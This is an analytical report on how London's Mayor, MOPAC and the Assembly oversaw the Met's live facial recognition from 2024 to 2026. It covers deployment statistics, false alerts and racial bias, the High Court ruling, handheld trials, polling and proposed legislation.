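On 11 October 2024 the Mayor nominated Kaya Comer-Schwartz as Deputy Mayor. She had led Islington Council for more than three years, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor intends to appoint Council leader Kaya Comer-Schwartz as new Deputy Mayor* (2024). Three months before her nomination, she had voted for a council motion calling for an immediate stop to live facial recognition (LFR) in Islington. The motion also asked for a letter urging the Mayor to have the Met, Transport for London and his other agencies refrain from using LFR there.

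The Police and Crime Committee asked Comer-Schwartz about that vote at her confirmation hearing on 23 October. She replied that "we all recognise" that such tactics must be ethical and proportionate, and that she looked forward to working with MOPAC to ensure they were. She also agreed that the Mayor should not interfere with the Met's operational independence.

Her answer did not explain what had changed since July. A deputy mayor could not order the cameras out of Islington because the police are operationally independent, but the motion had only called on the Mayor to ask, which a deputy mayor can also do. Instead, by January 2026 she was defending the technology, telling the Committee that it was "a key part" of the Met's work to reduce homicide and violence. She gave one example of MOPAC's influence, saying that its review of LFR had led to an increase in pixels, which reduced disproportionality.

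The London Assembly (2024) announced that the Committee planned to question her on 20 November 2024 about how MOPAC measures the effect of LFR on crime and public trust. The Committee did not keep pressing the issue in its formal work. *London Assembly Police and Crime Committee response to A New Met* (Ahmad, 2025), its reply to the Met's plan for 2025 to 2028, covers police stations, misconduct and the quality of officers' dress shirts, but does not mention facial recognition. Individual members, most of them Greens, did much of the investigating.

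### The Met's first annual report

In December 2024 the Mayor told Garbett that the Met would publish its first annual report on LFR in September 2025. The report appeared on 31 October 2025 and covered the year to September. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) summarised the main results: 203 deployments, more than 3 million faces, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. More than a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls.

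Of the people arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Met, and 85 had breached conditions such as those imposed on sex offenders. These figures add up to 981, more than the number of people arrested, so the categories presumably overlap.

More than half of the alerts did not lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) took the report to show that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met sees some of these checks as useful in themselves. At the 2025 Carnival, officers made 61 arrests, stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three of them in breach of their conditions. In Lewisham that July, an alert led officers to a sex offender who was breaching a court order by using a browser that hid his search history. He went to prison for 20 months, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).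 A camera is a fairly cheap way to find such people if they walk past, but most of the sex offenders stopped at the Carnival were obeying their conditions.

The report also said that LFR "boosts productivity" and avoids more expensive tactics. The Met made 4.7 arrests per deployment, but calculating the cost per arrest would also require knowing how many officers took part. Garbett (2025) asked the Mayor for evidence in December. The Met also said that LFR was helping to increase trust, citing the 74% of Londoners who trust the force, but that figure does not show what LFR contributed.

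#### Ten false alerts

The 10 false alerts amount to about 0.0003% of the faces scanned, but about 0.5% of the 2,077 alerts, or one in 208. Even the rate per alert is far lower than in the trials that Fussey and Murray watched, when most of the people whose identity officers checked had been wrongly flagged. The Met did not explain in its release how it classified alerts that officers did not follow up. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Thompson's much longer stop near London Bridge happened before the reporting year began.

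Eight of the ten were Black. Both Garbett and BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported the Met's reply that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on what proportion of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black and errors occurred at random, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If 40% were Black, it would happen about 1% of the time. So the result would be surprising unless the Met was scanning crowds with a very high proportion of Black people, or several of the errors had a common cause, such as one watchlist photo that resembled many passers-by.

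Ten cases are too few to measure any gap or identify its cause. The software might be less accurate on Black faces. The watchlists might also contain many Black people, which gives a Black passer-by more potential lookalikes, or the police might place cameras where more Black people walk past. Only the first is a fault in the software, but any of the three would increase the share of mistakes that affect Black Londoners.

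### The laboratory test and Fussey's objection

The Met relies on a study by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, as evidence that the software is fair. The NPL tested the software used by the Met and South Wales Police on images and video gathered in real operating conditions. It measured how accurate the software was overall and whether accuracy varied with race, age and sex. Errors are rare, so the testers used a supplementary set of faces to get enough data.

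The results depended on the match threshold. The NPL found no statistically significant bias at 0.6 or higher. The Met says it never goes below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64, and describes the system at those settings as accurate and balanced for ethnicity and gender. On its web page, in a copy on Civile.it, the Met says more cautiously that at some settings the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

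Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the Essex study of the trials, argued in August 2025 that the sample was far too small to support the Met's claims. The Guardian reported that the live tests took place in sunny weather at four sites in London and one in Cardiff, and lasted 34.5 hours in total. Test subjects mingled with crowds estimated at more than 130,000 people. Fussey said some other countries had tested for longer.

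His objection is a strong one, because a high threshold makes mistakes so rare for everybody that a test can fail to find a difference between groups even if one exists. The Met's claim of balance therefore goes further than the evidence supports, though this doesn't show that the software is biased at 0.64, and choosing a high threshold is a sensible precaution. The Met's own deployments now cover more than 20 times as many faces as the crowds in the NPL's live tests, so publishing the false alerts by ethnicity, threshold and location every year would gradually give better evidence of whether the groups differ.

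### Where the cameras go

In March 2025 Garbett's office reported that 92 of the 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the London average. These areas included Thornton Heath in Croydon (40% Black), Northumberland Park in Haringey (36%) and Deptford High Street in Lewisham (34%).

The total, 51% of deployments, is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysis does not say what share of all London areas are above the average. The cameras were evenly spread if that share is about half, but not if it is a third. The researchers also had to estimate some locations because the Met had not given Garbett the precise ones she asked for.

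Her later figures show a wider gap, though on a different measure. In 2025, 145 of the 231 deployments, or 63%, were in wards where the White share of the population was below the London average. Westminster, Croydon and Newham had the most deployments between 2020 and 2025, with 75, 55 and 35, while Barnet had one. Westminster also had by far the most per resident, but many people who walk through it live elsewhere. Thirty-one of Newham's 35 deployments came after the council voted in January 2023 against the use of LFR in the borough.

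The Met's explanation is that it deploys the cameras where there is crime. In the Enfield Dispatch's *Assembly member urges rethink on Met's use of facial recognition technology*, the Met said it had used them in all 32 boroughs and chose areas with "the greatest threat to public safety". The annual report also attributed demographic imbalances in alerts to the location of deployments, according to South West Londoner. This may well be true, but the question then becomes how the Met identifies a hotspot.

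Garbett asked in December 2025 whether the method was circular, because arrests made using the cameras could make an area look like a hotspot and bring the cameras back. Officers told her that an area's crime rate is based on crimes committed there, not arrests, which would prevent this. But the Met's policy also lets officers identify hotspots from police intelligence and "operational experience", which depend partly on where the police already spend their time. By February 2026 Garbett was still waiting for the Mayor to confirm the officers' account in writing.

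### The ethics panel's missing verdict

In December 2025 the Mayor said that the London Policing Ethics Panel had recently reviewed live facial recognition, assessed the Met against "five ethical conditions", and made recommendations that now guided his oversight. The conditions are presumably those the Mayor published in May 2019. A finding on whether the Met had satisfied them would have answered the question Berry raised at the launch.

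The text of this review does not appear to be publicly available, so the panel's finding on each of the five conditions is unknown. The Mayor said that the panel had assessed the Met against them, but not whether the force had passed. Comer-Schwartz was no more specific in April 2026, when she wrote that MOPAC used the panel's work to set its oversight priorities and was satisfied overall with the Met's policies, governance and controls. Without the review, Assembly Members cannot check whether the panel was also satisfied, or whether the Met has acted on the panel's recommendations.

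### The Mayor's position and the survey

The Mayor's support for LFR became firmer as its use grew. In July 2023 he told Russell that "appropriate use" could help the police find wanted offenders, suspected terrorists and vulnerable people, if it was proportionate, lawful, ethical and transparent. In December 2025 he said that technology including LFR "plays a vital role" in tackling crime. He said that the decision to deploy it was the Met's, and that his job was to make sure deployments were "legal, ethical and effective" and kept the public's trust.

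He cannot easily judge the third of those tests while the Met does not collect data on the costs. One benefit he named in 2023, finding missing people, has also yet to appear. Officers told Garbett in 2026 that there were no missing people on the watchlists, and that the Met had never deployed LFR because an area was a missing-person hotspot.

City Hall has better evidence on public trust. MOPAC's Public Attitude Survey for the last quarter of 2024/25 found that four in five Londoners supported LFR. Support rose to 85% for particular purposes, such as finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk to themselves. The annual report said majorities in every borough and demographic group were in favour. Neither the Met's press release nor Jacques's article gives the wording of the questions or says how many people answered them. The release also used the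 85% figure as if it measured support for LFR in general.

Support for police use of LFR can depend heavily on the purpose named in the survey question. In the ethics panel's 2019 survey, 57% of Londoners accepted police use of LFR in general and 83% accepted it for finding serious offenders. Support may have grown since then, but some of the apparent rise from 57% to 80% could come from differences between the two surveys' questions.

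## 2026: a critical report, a court ruling and an Assembly vote in favour

London had 97 homicides in 2025, the fewest since 2014. Comer-Schwartz partly credited LFR for the fall at the Police and Crime Committee's meeting on 28 January 2026, according to Open Council Network's *Police and Crime Committee* (2026), an AI-generated summary. LFR may have helped, because the cameras find people wanted for violence. But many things affect the number of homicides, and the Met had not evaluated how much LFR contributed.

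Garbett asked which crimes determine the hotspots where the Met deploys LFR, and what offences it mainly detects. The deputy mayor told the Committee that MOPAC carries out its own evaluations and passes the results to the Met. She also claimed that a higher pixel count had reduced disproportionality. This is plausible, because a sharper picture gives the software more detail to compare, but confirming it would require error rates by ethnicity from before and after the change. When Comer-Schwartz defended the software's fairness in April, she cited the National Physical Laboratory's test but no such comparison.

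### Garbett's report

Garbett published *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* on 10 February. It gives her own view as a Green member and does not speak for the Assembly. She made four recommendations:

1. The Met should stop using LFR immediately.
2. The Mayor and deputy mayor should ask the Government for a law that limits LFR to the most serious and urgent crimes and bans other uses by companies or public authorities.
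3. The Met should be honest about the true cost of deployments.
4. The Met should ensure that its tactics and technology are free from bias, and publish the assessments behind each deployment.

The first two amount to a pause until Parliament acts. Garbett told the Enfield Dispatch that "until those safeguards are in place, we should not be using LFR". Elsewhere in the report she goes further, arguing that the harm to civil liberties is too great to use it at all, an objection that even a strict law would not meet.

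Garbett's main argument is that no Act of Parliament specifically authorises LFR, so the police have decided for themselves that they may use it and how to regulate it. The Met agrees that there is no "dedicated legislation". Garbett quotes the Government's answer that data protection, equality and human rights law already govern LFR, along with police guidance. The lack of a dedicated law does not by itself make LFR unlawful. Garbett's argument is stronger on the question of who should set the limits. She contrasts London with the EU, which allows police to use such systems only for narrow purposes, such as finding abduction victims or suspects in listed serious crimes.

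Limits like those would rule out much of the Met's use of LFR. Theft and related offences were the most common reason for arrest in the Met's 2025 annual report, followed by breaches of orders and conditions, and the report listed no arrests for terrorism. Garbett also pointed to a case that the Met had led with in a press release, the arrest of a 36-year-old woman for failing to appear in court over an assault in 2004, when she was probably 15. But by April 2026 the Met had also used LFR to arrest more than 100 sex offenders, and about a quarter of all LFR arrests since the start of 2024 were for violence against women and girls.

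Garbett also rejects the comparison of LFR with ordinary CCTV, which films people without checking who they are. She thinks LFR is closer to taking everyone's fingerprints as they go shopping. The Met can reply that it deletes a passer-by's template immediately if there is no match, which reduces the intrusion, although the person has still been checked.

In September 2025 Hammersmith and Fulham Council said it was adding LFR to 20 CCTV cameras at ten locations. The Met's published figures don't include the council's use, and MOPAC oversees the Met but not councils. A national law could cover both the police and councils.

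### A budget line reveals the handheld trial

Garbett's report also pointed out that the Met had budgeted £763,000 for operator-initiated (handheld) facial recognition in 2025-26, although the force's website said that it "does not presently use" the technology. The Met's interim chief financial officer had given the Assembly the budget figure.

The Mayor confirmed a six-month pilot with about 100 devices when Garbett questioned him on 26 February, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). He said the devices would let officers check a person's details on the spot instead of arresting them and taking them to a police station, Computer Weekly reported. That would spare some people an arrest, but it could also lead officers to check people they would otherwise have let go. Big Brother Watch found that officers in South Wales were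 almost four times as likely to scan non-white people in this way as white people.

The website may have been literally correct in February, since the Met did not announce until November that 100 officers were trying out the devices on the streets, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). But the force had already budgeted for them, and Londoners found out because an Assembly Member followed up a figure in a letter. MOPAC probably knew sooner, because a sum that large would normally need the deputy mayor's approval.

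### The deputy mayor's letter

Comer-Schwartz replied to Garbett's report on 9 April, in the letter in which she declared MOPAC "satisfied" with the Met's controls. The published version also says that the technology "does lead to" significant bias at the Met's match threshold. She almost certainly meant "does not", because she was citing the laboratory test as reassurance.

She did not address the recommendation on costs. On legislation, however, she was closer to Garbett than the word "satisfied" suggests. Drawing on the ethics panel's advice, MOPAC had told the Home Office that it welcomed the Government's proposals for a new legal framework and regulator. It also asked for:

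- an agreed "serious harm" threshold for the use of "intrusive tools"
- national standards, with approved methods for testing reliability, validity and bias
- a clear definition of the technologies covered, across all law enforcement uses
- robust authorisation procedures, with independent oversight and scrutiny

MOPAC could think the Met's controls adequate and still want national rules without contradicting itself. But some of these requests could change what the Met does. At present a superintendent normally authorises a deployment, or an inspector in urgent cases, and neither needs outside agreement. The Met's policy also allows deployments aimed at theft, which a serious-harm threshold might rule out.

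Comer-Schwartz did not say how serious the harm should be, or whether LFR counts as an intrusive tool, so it is unclear how much of the Met's current use MOPAC would want to end. The Mayor could write a threshold into his Police and Crime Plan without waiting for Parliament.

### The High Court ruling

On 21 April the High Court dismissed a claim by Shaun Thompson, whom officers had wrongly stopped near London Bridge, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They had begun the case in May 2024 to challenge an earlier version of the Met's policy. The Met accepted that some of the policy's wording was unclear and could make its approach look more permissive than it intended, and asked the court to pause the case while the force reviewed it. The Met published the current policy that September.

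The case may have influenced the new wording but did not prompt the review, which the Met had decided on in March 2024. The Met later paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their challenge to the old policy and challenged the new one instead. Holgate and Farbey record that the court therefore had to decide only whether the September 2024 policy was lawful.

The claimants argued that LFR lacked the clear legal basis that human rights law requires, because the policy let officers use it in almost any busy place in London.

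According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges disagreed and found that the rules on why, where and against whom the Met may use LFR, taken together, adequately limit officers' discretion. The number of people passing a camera is not one of the criteria, and some quiet places qualify as crime hotspots while many busy ones do not. The judges also held that the policy avoids the faults the Court of Appeal found in South Wales in 2020, where the police had no clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where they could put the cameras.

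The claimants had also objected that officers could use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot. The court read this as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge rather than an individual officer's hunch. That reading answers the complaint about arbitrary choices but does less to answer Garbett's concern about circularity, since a whole force's experience can also be circular.

The court did not decide whether the benefits of LFR justify the loss of privacy. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, or that the Met had breached its duty under the Equality Act to consider the effects on different groups. On the evidence before them, the judges were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful. They refused to admit a professor's analysis of how much of London the policy covers, because it did not help with the legal question.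 Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Someone could still challenge a particular deployment as disproportionate.

The ruling weakens one part of Garbett's argument. She had written that no law gives the police the power to use LFR, but even the claimants accepted that the Met has that power. Her case for legislation still holds, because the safeguards the court approved are in a policy that the Commissioner adopted and can revise.

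Rowley overstated the judgment. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, he said it confirmed that the force was using LFR "responsibly and with care", but the judges had stressed that the merits of the technology were not their concern. He also urged Parliament not to "over-regulate", less than two weeks after the deputy mayor had described MOPAC's request for new national rules.

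According to Open Council Network, Deputy Commissioner Jukes welcomed the ruling at the Police and Crime Committee on 20 May, and the committee also discussed using LFR next to protest sites. The court had given weight to the policy's requirement that officers consider whether a deployment would discourage lawful protest. If the Met uses LFR near a demonstration, protection for protesters will depend largely on how seriously officers take that requirement.

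### The West End and the Assembly's vote

In late June the Met said it would extend its use of LFR and drones. Rowley argued that "policing today will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" (AFP, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). The plans included the West End and Soho, and critics accused the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation (Computer Weekly, *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, 2026). Both areas are in Westminster, which already had more deployments than any other borough.

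On 2 July the Assembly voted 14 to 3 for a motion supporting the Met's continued use of LFR. Two Conservatives, Emma Best and Neil Garratt, proposed and seconded it. The London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the totals but not how each member voted. No party has 14 members, so the motion had support from more than one. The three opponents may have been the three Greens, whose party has led the opposition to LFR. The other eight of the 25 members abstained or were absent.

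Like the Met's statement on the court ruling, the motion cites more than 2,100 arrests, and 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025. The arrest total was already out of date, since The Star had put it at around 2,500 in May. The motion leaves out another figure in the Met's statement, that more than 1,400 people had been charged or cautioned, about two-thirds of the number of arrests. That figure is better evidence of the technology's value than the arrests alone.

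The motion called LFR "increasingly incredibly accurate". The system makes far fewer errors than it did in the trials, but the Met had reported 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025, so the newer figure of 12 does not show that accuracy is still improving. The motion also welcomed the High Court's "confirmation" that the policy complies with human rights law, which is a fair account of the result, although proportionality was not in dispute. The motion acknowledged that many Londoners have "legitimate concerns", but did not mention the cost of LFR or that eight of the ten people recorded in the annual report as wrongly flagged were Black.

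The Assembly asked the Mayor and Commissioner to write to every borough council to reassure them about LFR and ask whether they support its use in their areas. In the London Assembly's *Mayor should gauge London Boroughs' support for Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Best described this as advancing the technology "in partnership with London boroughs". The replies would give City Hall a fuller picture of where councils object, but would not bind the Met, which kept using LFR in Newham after the council voted against it. The motion did not specify what should happen if a borough refused its support.

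### The Mayor and Oxford Street

The Mayor strongly supported LFR when Assembly Members questioned him on 16 July. He credited it with more than 2,000 arrests and said it could deter crime, according to Open Council Network's *London Assembly (Mayor's Question Time)* (2026). He also confirmed the expansion into central London and discussed using it at events such as the Notting Hill Carnival. Deterrence is harder to demonstrate than arrests, because the Met would need to compare crime near the cameras with crime in similar places without them, and check that offenders had not moved elsewhere.

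In August the press reported that the Mayor wanted permanent LFR cameras on Oxford Street as part of his plan to pedestrianise it, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition cameras to be installed in Oxford Street* (2026). In *Oxford Street facial recognition plans* (2026), the human rights group Liberty called the prospect "a significant expansion of surveillance in public spaces" and demanded full transparency about the safeguards.

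The proposal is hard to reconcile with the deputy mayor's statement in April that using LFR is a decision "solely" for the Met. Officers would still decide when to switch the cameras on and whom to look for, but a Mayor who suggests a site for permanent cameras helps to shape how the police use LFR. He would also be scrutinising a scheme he had promoted.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

After the court ruling, Rowley said the public was "firmly on our side" and that around 80% of Londoners supported LFR to help keep them safe. A Home Office survey from January 2025 found less support across England and Wales, with 64% supporting police facial recognition "to some degree" and 11% opposing it, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But in August, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported polling in which most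 Londoners raised concerns, including about errors, racial bias, privacy and surveillance.

These results can all be true, because people can support LFR and also worry about it. If 80% of Londoners support it and more than 50% have concerns, more than 30% must do both. Someone might want the police to use LFR to find a wanted rapist but still worry about being misidentified themselves.

The wording of survey questions also affects the results. Support was higher in the earlier London surveys when the question named serious offenders, and a question that lists possible problems could lower it. Neither kind of question measures whether people would accept a 17,000-name watchlist that includes people wanted for theft, or whether they want Parliament to set the limits. A more useful survey would describe how the Met uses LFR and ask people to choose between specific rules.

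### The regulator, the promised law and the December hearing

The Information Commissioner's Office audited five police forces in England and Wales and found inconsistent compliance. It called for better senior oversight, training and record keeping, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Compliance was better for LFR than for retrospective searches of police databases. The findings cover the five forces as a group and do not assess the Met individually. But they suggest that City Hall should examine retrospective searches more closely, as it has given them much less attention than LFR.

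In November another Assembly committee, the Budget and Performance Committee, wrote a letter about how MOPAC judges whether AI tools are good value for money (London Assembly's *Budget and Performance Committee letter on value for money of AI tools* (2026)). Before MOPAC could judge this for LFR, the Met would have to record what a deployment costs, including officers' time.

The Government had consulted on a new legal framework for police facial recognition from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. In January it published a white paper on police reform that promised a dedicated legal framework and 40 more LFR vans for England and Wales. Garbett objected that ministers were expanding the technology while still asking the public about it. In July the Mayor was still discussing the need for a legal framework for AI in policing.

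On 2 December the Police and Crime Committee held a hearing on the Met's use of AI in frontline policing. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that Liberty told members public trust in this use was low and called current transparency inadequate. The Committee also heard from Louis Mosley of Palantir UK, whose software the Met was piloting after the deputy mayor blocked the larger contract in May. Benali Hamdache, a Green member of the Committee, called for legislation.
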